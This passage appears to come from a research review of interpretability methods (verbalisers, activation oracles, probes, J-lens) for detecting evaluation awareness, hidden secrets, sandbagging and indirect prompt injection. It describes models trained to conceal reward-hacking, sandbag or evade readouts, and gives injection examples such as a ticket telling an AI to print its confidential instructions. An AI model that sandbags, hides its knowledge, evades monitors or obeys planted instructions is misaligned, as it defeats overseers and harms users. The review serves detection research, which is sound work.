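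Some of the recognition may also be obvious from the text. One flagged description on SWE-bench read "Consistent with swebench task format", which a person who knew the benchmark could also notice from the prompt. When the researchers made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, the measured rates fell or stayed the same. The rates from a detector that uses only the text might have changed in the same way.

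Steering provides better evidence because it acts on the activations. When the researchers added a vector representing "being tested" to the model's activations, the measured rate rose on all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector lowered it. This happened even on benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test.

The measure can still miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than contained such statements, apparently because the 50 random tokens mostly fell elsewhere in a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it to compare evaluations and don't treat a rate of 20% as the model's true rate of suspicion.

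The audit experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Reward models score a model's answers during training. The model also learned to conceal what it was doing. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe and found descriptions that linked the chocolate in it to known reward-model biases. The autoencoder did not noticeably increase the number of odd behaviours auditors found. It also did not help when auditors could search the data from the first stage of training, because a search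 for "reward model" quickly turned up the planted documents.

### Does the verbaliser only restate the input?

A verbaliser can give correct answers without learning anything about the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed this on a common benchmark that asks for facts such as the currency of the United States. If the target has processed "United States", a verbaliser only needs to recover the country's name from the activation and can then supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

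They compared two verbalisers with a baseline that received the original text and the question but no activations. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model on questions about activations, as in one part of the oracles' later training. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model without this training. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text baseline both averaged 64% accuracy over six kinds of question, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the text baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

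Li and colleagues next trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary language model. That language model averaged 64%, the same as LIT. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbaliser to score well by restating and interpreting it.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, they taught a target facts about invented people, such as their home countries and favourite foods, and asked about them. Three versions of the facts differed in how easily a model could guess them:

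| Facts taught to the target | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit stereotypes about the person's name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The figures are average accuracies over six attributes for Llama. When a name suggests a country, the verbaliser can guess correctly. Shuffling the facts removes most of this advantage. Both methods fail completely on invented facts, although the target model had learned them. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled facts partly because it gets many attempts at each question and only one has to be correct.

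When the target had learned shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. Li and colleagues then taught the invented facts to the verbaliser instead of the target. LIT gave the invented answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target's activations could not have supplied the invented values, so the verbaliser's answers reflected its own training rather than the target's knowledge.

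Activation Oracles partly answer this objection. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, in which the target processed only "My name is" and a name. They had trained the oracle on the original model, so its weights did not contain the new facts. With the full training data, oracles for the open-weight models reached about 14% accuracy, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, though additional training data made no clear difference. So the oracles extracted some knowledge that was in neither the text nor their own weights. But the targets themselves correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the same facts when asked directly, so the oracles were a poor way of getting that knowledge.

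The evidence for the autoencoder has different weaknesses in different experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on the tests they used to track training. In their audit, they started the autoencoder from the altered Haiku model, so the verbaliser already had some knowledge of the planted documents in its own weights. This hardly matters for an auditor, because the target model had learned the same things, but it does matter for any claim about what the target represented at a particular token.

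One result suggests that the activation still contributed to the audit. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias. This fits earlier work, which found features for that idea only at the earlier layer. The Russian case is more direct evidence against the objection, because "Mom is sleeping in the next" gives a reader almost no reason to think of Russian, and the SAE provides a separate check.

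In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later changed an oracle's training to address the objection. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts, then write a question about the second part that might be answered from the first part's activations but not easily from its words. Replacing the old questions with these raised the oracle's score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Three further changes, including using activations from several layers, raised it to 0.435.

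Bauer and colleagues also compared an oracle with a model that reads the text, asking both why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens and 1.26 with only the last activation. Qwen3-8B, given the full text and the same question, scored lower than 2.10. A stronger model reading the text might close that gap. They report that in many other settings, reading the model's written reasoning leads to the same insight, and that oracles they trained further for particular tasks did not beat linear probes.

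### Invented details

Verbalisers' descriptions often contain made-up claims. For the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", one description included "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the text. Another description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026), 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims naming people, places or other entities and 24% of claims about details.

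A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The same study trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, and started one of them on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started on honest summaries, but only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text. Even for the honest version, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

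The reconstructor can recover activations from false descriptions if the descriptions vary consistently with the activations. If the verbaliser always wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" for Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn to translate one into the other. The false summaries also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the end of the text, scored 0.67, so a small amount of true information may account for most of the score.

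Reinforcement learning removed irrelevant additions more easily. When every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text. They can also delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsens it more on average, but the measurement is too noisy to settle individual cases. For claims about what the model was thinking, the researchers look for support from other methods, such as SAE features, changes to the prompt or a search of the training data.

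Oracles need extra care because a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times. On a test with secret words, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Repeating the question can't expose an error that the verbaliser makes every time, such as one based on a stereotype about a name.

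The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers can first select passages with readouts that need less compute, as in the cascades for harmful requests, and then use the autoencoder only on those that need an explanation.

Other methods can change how a description is interpreted, even when it seems to fit. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 as the tool's result. At the next token, the verbaliser produced the description "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". The researchers traced which earlier features had influenced the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool, and that this result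 outweighed the tool's. References to deception appeared only when the model was already misreporting the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive the user.

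## Models that hold a known secret

Researchers could check the verbaliser's output about the calculation tool because they had rigged the tool. In ordinary conversations, nobody knows for certain what a model has detected or left unstated, so there is no known correct answer to score a readout against. Human labels don't solve this, because they record how a person understood the text, not what the model represents. Researchers therefore train a model to hold a particular secret or habit, then count how often they can identify it from a readout.

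Such tests are based on the idea that a model must represent a secret to use it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model hinted at the word "smile" without writing it, and a sparse autoencoder feature for "smile" was active on several tokens of its reply.

### Whether planting makes content easier to read

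Planted content may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject. The change in their activations revealed the subject even on unrelated text, and it obscured the traces of ordinary chat training. A trait learned from varied data during ordinary training would probably leave a much weaker signal.

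Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily a habit can be read from a model. They gave 61 small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The results from oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens still varied greatly with the training method. The habit was often harder to read when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a natural trait would arise. It was generally much harder to read in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

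Planting content can also make it harder to read, because narrow training damages models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from the same collection. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The sample is small, and the training method could have affected both how much knowledge a model kept and how well the lens worked. Still, we can't treat a score on planted content as an upper limit for natural content.

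### The secret-word game

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative versions learned to give clues without saying the word. Strict versions also learned to refuse when a user tries to extract it. Half of the 20 versions trained only on this game, and the other half on an equal mixture of the game and ordinary conversations.

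The researchers then asked three kinds of activation oracle to name the word. The original oracle was trained on activations from Qwen3-8B before it had a secret, the own-word oracle on activations from a model with the word under test, and the other-word oracles on activations from models with different words. The table shows how often each kind named the exact word, averaged over the five words, for cooperative models trained only on the game.

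| Condition | What happens | Original oracle | Other-word oracles | Own-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | The user asks for a clue | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Demand | The user tries to extract the word, for example by posing as an administrator | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Think | The user asks the model to think of the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Fixed reply | The user asks for a clue, but the researchers supply a neutral reply such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
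| Off-topic | The user asks something unrelated, such as a sum | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed reply, "I understand", gives the best evidence that activations can reveal more than the text. It contains no clue to the secret word, so a detector limited to the text would have to guess, but the original oracle named the word in about two thirds of cases. The replies that contain clues are weaker evidence, because a reader might guess "leaf" from a clue about trees and the study didn't measure how often the clues alone are enough.

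It did much worse on the strict models trained only on the game, which are the models an auditor would most need to read. It named the word in 44% of cases when the user asked for a hint, in 2% with a fixed reply and never when the user demanded the word.

### Recognising the model instead of the word

Linear probes seemed to do far better than the oracles. Using the average activation over a reply, they identified the secret word, or the absence of one, with at least 98% accuracy in every condition, compared with about 17% for guessing. The conditions included one in which the model was calculating 15 times 27.

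But these probes may not have detected the word. Four models share each word, and each model produced about 100 replies per condition. Bersia and Gaintseva split the replies, rather than the models, between training and testing, so the probe was trained on replies from every model it was tested on. Training a model on its word shifts its activations in a way particular to that model. A probe could learn to recognize the activations of the four "leaf" models and label their new replies "leaf", even if none of those shifts had anything to do with leaves. It could probably do equally well if the five words were shuffled among the twenty models.

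A stricter test would use only models that the probes were not trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva came close by training probes on one type of model under one condition and testing them on the other combinations. They report that the probes transferred well, which makes it less likely that they only recognised individual models. However, models with the same secret word share much of their training data, which could leave common traces besides the word. The transfer test also left out the off-topic condition, where the near-perfect score is most suspicious.

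The researchers also used the logit lens, which doesn't need labels. Applied to a single activation, it mostly reflected what all replies have in common, so they applied it to the difference made by fine-tuning:

δ = (average activation of the secretive model) − (average activation of the original model),

using the same set of prompts for both. The model's output step then ranks all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary by how well they fit δ. A high rank for "leaf" is better evidence than a correct probe label, because the probe only had to choose among six options.

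For hints from the cooperative models trained only on the game, the lens ranked "leaf", "moon" and "wave" in the top ten, "flag" about 40th and "book" about 1,000th. With the fixed reply, "book" fell to about 98,000th. The typical rank with shuffled labels was 79,000, so the lens found no sign of "book", although the probe was right every time in the same condition. Either the models represent the word in a form that the output step doesn't pick up, or the probe recognised the models rather than the word.

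Narrow training can create a misleading signal on off-topic prompts. In the models trained only on the game, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" still ranked between about 350th and 730th when the user asked something unrelated. In the models also trained on ordinary conversations, they fell to between 21,000th and 39,000th on unrelated questions but stayed in the top ten for hints. Mixing the training data therefore removed most of the misleading signal but kept the representation that the model uses to give clues.

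### An oracle that misses its own word

An oracle trained on activations from the "leaf" model became especially bad at reporting "leaf", although this training might be expected to make it better at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed this with a model that held two secret words. For hints from this model, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.01 and "moon" 0.24. The "moon" oracle gave them 0.07 and 0.14, and the original oracle gave them 0.06 and 0.32. An oracle's failure to report a secret word therefore depends on its training and not only on the model it reads.

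It is less clear why training has this effect. The paper's main text describes each oracle as a copy of the model it reads, in which case it could have inherited that model's tendency not to say the word. But the appendix describes every oracle as an addition to the original Qwen3-8B, with the oracles differing only in the source of their training activations. If the appendix is right, the oracle probably learned to ignore traces of "leaf" because they were present throughout its training but almost never helped it answer a question.

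The problem seems to arise when the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "leaf", it rose from 0.14 to about 0.29, still well below the original oracle's 0.63. Probes on the own-word oracles' activations also identified the word about 93% of the time for hints. But the researchers again trained and tested these probes on the same secretive models, so the probe results are weaker evidence than the effect of removing the changes.

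An auditor could not have spotted the error from the "leaf" oracle's confidence. On hints from the "leaf" model, that oracle assigned its most likely answer a probability of 0.86, slightly more than the original oracle's 0.80, so asking the same question several times would probably not expose the error. An oracle trained before the model acquired its secret is safer, but an auditor who receives only the finished model can't train one.

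### Answers that a model knows but withholds

A model can also hide its abilities. It might answer test questions wrongly on purpose to appear less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model is hiding the right one or doesn't know it.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows the Concealed Information Test from forensic psychology. In this test, an examiner presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto adapts this to a multiple-choice question and reads the model's activation at the last token of each option.

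To find out what recognition looks like, Dingeto uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. Averaging over these questions gives the direction

w = average of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong),

where x_correct is the activation at the correct option and x_wrong stands for the activations at the others. On a new question, each option's score is x·w, and the model appears to recognise the option with the highest score. The detector compares this option with the answer that the model gave:

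D = highest score − score of the chosen option.

Suppose that options A to D score 0.2, 1.9, 0.4 and −0.1. The score difference D is 0 if the model answers B and 1.5 if it answers C. A difference of 1.5 suggests that the model recognised B and withheld it. If the model doesn't know the answer, the scores should be closer together, so the difference should be small whichever option it chooses.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The readout identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer. Its accuracy was 0.93 on a model that other researchers had trained to perform well only after receiving a password.

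The readout is also less accurate when the model lacks the knowledge. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, its accuracy on Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is permanently gone, because a little further training can sometimes restore it.

Steering experiments suggest that Gemma uses this direction. Adding it at the tokens of a wrong option made the model choose that option in 19% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

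### When the false answer is confident

Dingeto compared the internal detector with one that uses only the model's output, including the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Both had to distinguish hidden answers from unknown ones. On a model that Dingeto had trained to sandbag, the internal detector reached an AUROC of 0.72, the output-only detector 0.65, and a baseline using only the text 0.52. On the password-locked model, the three scored 0.89, 0.85 and 0.66 respectively, and combining the internal and output detectors gave 0.93.

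The password-locked model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, which made them easier to detect from the output. To test confident lies, Dingeto prompted Gemma 2 9B to deceive and grouped its false answers by confidence. The output-only detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 in the least confident group to 0.68 in the most confident, because the output probabilities for a confident lie are much like those for a confident honest answer. The internal detector's AUROC stayed near 0.95.

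This is the clearest advantage for activations in the study, but it comes from one model and an easier task, distinguishing false answers from honest answers to the same questions. An honest answer is usually the option that the model recognises, so D is close to zero. Scores are less predictable for questions the model cannot answer, which helps explain why the internal detector reached only 0.72 when it had to separate answers the model was hiding from answers it did not know.

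The method also needs a list of possible answers and, for the detector, a copy of the model from before it learned to conceal. A developer would usually have such a copy, but an outside auditor might not.

A model can also learn to evade the readout. Dingeto trained a model whose activations no longer revealed the right option when it was sandbagging. But it then answered only 11% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Over many questions, one could tell from the answers alone that it was avoiding the right option.

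### A sign for unspoken suspicion

A model's secret word stays the same in every conversation, so a probe can find the word by identifying the model. A model's suspicion that it is being tested varies between prompts, so researchers need a label for each prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supply that label itself.

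Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. In the main tests, a system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional company's models.

How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the system prompt says about evaluation. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the prompt ruled out an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every collection. Without such a statement, it appears mostly when prompts look like exam questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a large multiple-choice test but in 0.2% of replies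 to staged office scenarios in which a model might resort to blackmail.

Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts and 18 ways of questioning an oracle. They built all of them on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what § means. All three kinds of method worked best at the position just before the model began reasoning. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the sign from that position.

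| Prompts | Best probe | J-lens, original words | J-lens, extended words | Best oracle question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with added signs of a test | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Harmful tasks with placeholders that hint at a test | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

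On the reasoning problems, a detector that uses only surface features of the text beats all of these readouts. The prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The study has no text classifier for the other three collections, so we can't tell whether the activations added anything beyond the text there.

The best probe's score may be due to luck. Donnelly and colleagues also tested 12 neutral directions, choosing the layers the same way, and the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. The oracle's lead is also doubtful, because the same model without oracle training scored 0.362 on the same question. Reversing that model's answers would have given 0.638, slightly more than the oracle's 0.632, although nobody could have known in advance to reverse them.

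### How much the word list decides

Measuring suspicion with the J-lens requires choosing which words in its readout indicate it. The original list, which Donnelly and colleagues took from Anthropic's work on the J-lens, contains only "fictional" and "simulation". Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the lens gives to these words, minus the same quantity for 100 unrelated nouns such as "bicycle" and "guitar". The extended list contains dozens of words related to evaluation, such as "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", and its score subtracts the same quantity for words related to real use, such as "customer" and "production".

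Suppose the lens gives 2% of its probability to the evaluation words and 0.1% to the words for real use on an exam question, but 0.2% and 0.4% on an ordinary request. The extended scores are ln(2/0.1) ≈ 3.0 and ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ −0.7, which clearly separate the two prompts. If "fictional" and "simulation" together get 0.01% on both prompts and the unrelated nouns get 0.1%, the original score is ln(0.01/0.1) ≈ −2.3 both times. With the same lens and activations, the method then seems to work with the extended list but not with the original one.

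Something similar probably happened in the study. Anthropic's researchers had used the lens on a staged story about an executive's affair, which the word "fictional" suits, but an exam question isn't fictional. The § sign mostly marks exam-like questions and hardly ever appears in staged office scenarios. A median of 0.531 therefore shows that the original words don't predict this sign, but it doesn't show that they would miss a model's suspicion that a story is staged.

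The extended list's 0.717 needs just as much caution. The new score changes both the words it counts and the words it subtracts, so the improvement may not come from the longer list of evaluation words alone. The new score was also the best of the 22 J-lens scores on the same labels used to test them, and it was still close to chance on the prompts with placeholders.

A longer list also risks false positives, because the J-lens responds to words that a text merely mentions. The extended list includes "score", "trial" and "experiment", so a question about football results or a court case might raise the list's score even if the model represents no suspicion. Researchers could measure this effect by scoring random word lists of the same length. To avoid picking a list that works only by chance, they could choose the words using one set of prompts and test them on another.

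## Instructions hidden inside documents

Attackers can plant instructions in a document that a model reads. Suppose a company has an AI agent summarise its support tickets. In one ticket, an attacker describes a login problem, gives a phone number, and then orders "the AI processing this ticket" to skip the summary and print its confidential instructions. This is called an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never writes to the agent directly. The company's own software passes on the order with the rest of the ticket. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the ticket as one sequence of tokens, with no firm barrier between them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which an attacker obtained internal data by sending one email, and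 the user did not have to click on it.

The order in the ticket is explicit, but the words don't show that the user didn't authorize it. A keyword list can catch "ignore your previous instructions", but tickets and emails also contain many legitimate instructions to people, such as a request to call back before noon. Kale and Vishwanath therefore count a text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A detector that reads only the ticket has no access to that request, so it can only infer from tone and format whether the text is an injection.

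### Five signals on the same attacks

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from the internal states of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless documents, all in the same template, with one field for the trusted task and another for the external content. An attack counted as successful only if the reply materially did what the attacker wanted, so quoting or refusing the attacker's instruction did not count. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

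| Signal | What it reads | What its training or selection examples distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | The activation at the last token of the prompt | Prompts with and without an injection |
| Attention Tracker | How the last token divides its attention between task and document | Ordinary sentences and simple injections |
| Role probe | Whether the document's activations resemble those of a system message, the developer's standing instructions | The same web texts in different roles |
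| Exposure probe | The activation just before the reply | Whether an agent has just received a tool result with an injection |
| J-lens score | Words related to attacks in J-lens readouts | Prompts with and without an injection |

For the attention signal, the researchers kept only attention heads that clearly shifted away from the task during simple attacks, 19 on Qwen and 12 on Gemma. Each head's score is

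1 − A(task) / (A(task) + A(document)),

where A is the share of attention that the last token pays to each part. If a head gives 6% of its attention to the task and 2% to the document, the score is 0.25. If an injected order reverses the two shares, it rises to 0.75.

The role probe comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). They argue that a model infers who is speaking from how a text sounds, so it can mistake a command on a web page for one from the user. Training the probe on identical texts in different roles keeps it from learning the topic instead of the role.

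The J-lens returns ranked lists of words, so Gupta and Tembey converted them into a single score. They recorded how high "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison" ranked and whether these words reached the top ten. They did the same for a longer list covering ideas such as false authority and data theft. They then trained a logistic regression on summaries of these ranks and counts, using 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts, so the score needs labeled data even though the lens does not.

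The readouts came from up to four positions in the injected text, from the start of the reply, and from its first 20 tokens. The score therefore depends partly on what the model has already written, so unlike the other four signals, it can't be used to block an attack before the reply begins.

The next table gives AUROCs for separating each group of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless documents.

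| Signal | Qwen, failed attacks | Qwen, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens score | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| PIShield | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.636 | 0.887 |
| Role probe | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Exposure probe | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.615 | 0.855 |

The J-lens score detects failed attacks better than successful ones on both models. On Gemma, it is barely better than guessing at detecting successful attacks. The attention signal detects successful attacks better than failed ones.

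A single AUROC for all attacks hides this difference because it averages the figures for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the share of each. On Qwen, where 40% of attacks succeeded, the J-lens score reaches 0.811 overall and the attention signal 0.794. If 60% had succeeded, with the same figures for each group, the J-lens score would fall to 0.792 and the attention signal would rise to 0.846. The researchers raised the share of successful attacks by replacing 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that worked.

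### Recognising an order and obeying it

A blatant attack is easy to notice and therefore easy to refuse. One document told Gemma to act as a program with full disk access and list every user's password. Gemma instead described the "jailbreak techniques" in the text. A less conspicuous order can bring up fewer suspicious words and still control the reply. For example, an internal note in a ticket about travel expenses asked for administrators' web addresses instead of a summary, and Qwen supplied plausible ones.

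The model can obey such a note only by using it while writing the reply, and the attention signal measures that use fairly directly. The J-lens score measures signs that the model represents something as suspicious. Refusals may also help this score, since a reply that opens by declining the order would probably bring up some of the listed words.

Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or source. One such difference is a passage added to the end of the strengthened attacks, which presents the order as authoritative and could itself attract attention. This passage can't be the main explanation for the gap in the attention signal, because the gap is about the same on both models even though only 53 of Qwen's 800 successful attacks contain the passage, compared with 234 of Gemma's 569.

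Their broader account, in which detectors of an injection's presence catch failed attacks more often than successful ones, does not fit the exposure probe. Like PIShield, it is a linear probe that reads the end of the prompt and was trained to detect whether an injection is present, but it catches successful attacks more often. The training examples may matter more than the type of signal. PIShield was trained on single prompts, and the exposure probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle banking, office work, chat and travel. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a probe on AgentDojo, and when they tested it on applications outside its training data, most of the attacks it missed were ones the agent had ignored.

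The exposure probe is based on *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026). They label a turn, a point at which the agent reasons and acts, as exposed if the latest tool result contains an injection, whatever the agent does next. Exposure, recognition and compliance are separate events. On Qwen3-8B, probes for exposure reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 in unfamiliar settings, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed reached 0.825 to 0.891.

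Dong and colleagues then examined 634 exposed turns that the probe had flagged. GPT-5.4 read the agent's written reasoning and its action at each turn:

| What the agent did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

These turns came from the two hardest settings in AgentDojo's banking and travel tasks, so the shares may not hold elsewhere. The 47% is also not an attack success rate, because, judging by the reported precision and recall, about 140 turns without a safe response belonged to attacks that eventually failed. But the table shows that an agent can register an injection internally, name it in its reasoning and still not defend itself.

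Dong and colleagues used the probe to narrow this gap. When its score was high, they started the agent's reasoning with a few sentences warning that the tool result might contain an unrelated task. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the warning at every turn worked almost as well against attacks, but the agent then completed only 54.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the warning depended on the probe's score. The remaining failures show that the agent's actions can still diverge from its reasoning. In one, the reasoning began with the warning and went on to identify the right Paris restaurant for the user, but the agent then sent an email to an outside address, as the attacker had ordered.

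In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it. Both used attention shares much like those in the formula above. The detection probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on six models. As Gupta and Tembey note, the detection probe's score separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the prediction probe averaged 0.953.

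The distinction matters because a document with an injection usually also contains material the user needs. With the simplest prompt for classifying sentiment, 322 of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B failed without any defence. A detector that rejects every injection would reject all 322 documents. The two probes combined rejected 12.4% of the 322 and let through successful attacks in 1.6% of all 500 cases.

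A general text detector can't fully distinguish attacks that work from attacks that fail, because the same attack may work on one model and fail on another, and the detector gives a document the same score whichever model will process it. Activations and attention come from the model under attack, so they can reflect this difference. However, a text classifier trained on which attacks worked on that model could learn some of the same pattern, and would be the fair comparison for a detector that uses activations or attention.

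Information about an injection can be readable in an agent's activations without controlling what the agent does next. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) estimated directions from the activations of agents that had obeyed attacks and agents that had resisted them, then edited new activations along these directions. Edits inside the injected text or just before the agent acted made attacks succeed less often, while edits at random positions had little effect. In their controlled tests on Qwen, the layers where a probe could detect whether a text was an instruction came before the layers where edits strongly changed the agent's choice of tool. The birdhouse study found the same order for a sender's intent.

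### Probes that recognise the dataset

A detector can also score well without tracking exposure, recognition or compliance. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of injections, other attacks and ordinary text. Most of these datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. For example, one harmless dataset consists of emails from the company Enron, which a probe can classify correctly from their layout without detecting whether any of them contains an order to an AI.

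The usual test can't reveal this because the prompts it randomly holds out come from the same datasets as the prompts used to train the probe. Fomin instead used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which removes a whole dataset from training, tests the probe on it and repeats this for every dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one about once in 11 comparisons instead of once in 250. On the other three models in the main comparison, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

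A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from sparse-autoencoder features with 96.6% accuracy, so the probes could have used this shortcut. It is harder to prove that they did. Removing the 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, apparently because other features carried the same information. Some of the drop may instead be due to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

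Part of the drop in AUROC could also come from the calculation, because Fomin pooled the scores of many separately trained probes, and their scales may differ. But *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test on 29 datasets and averaged the separate AUROCs instead of pooling scores, and its best probe's AUROC still fell from 0.998 to 0.918.

Detectors that read only the text also do worse on types of attack that were not in their training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned text classifier was 100% accurate when the data was split at random, but 75.5% accurate when the test consisted mostly of three types of attack missing from the training data. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

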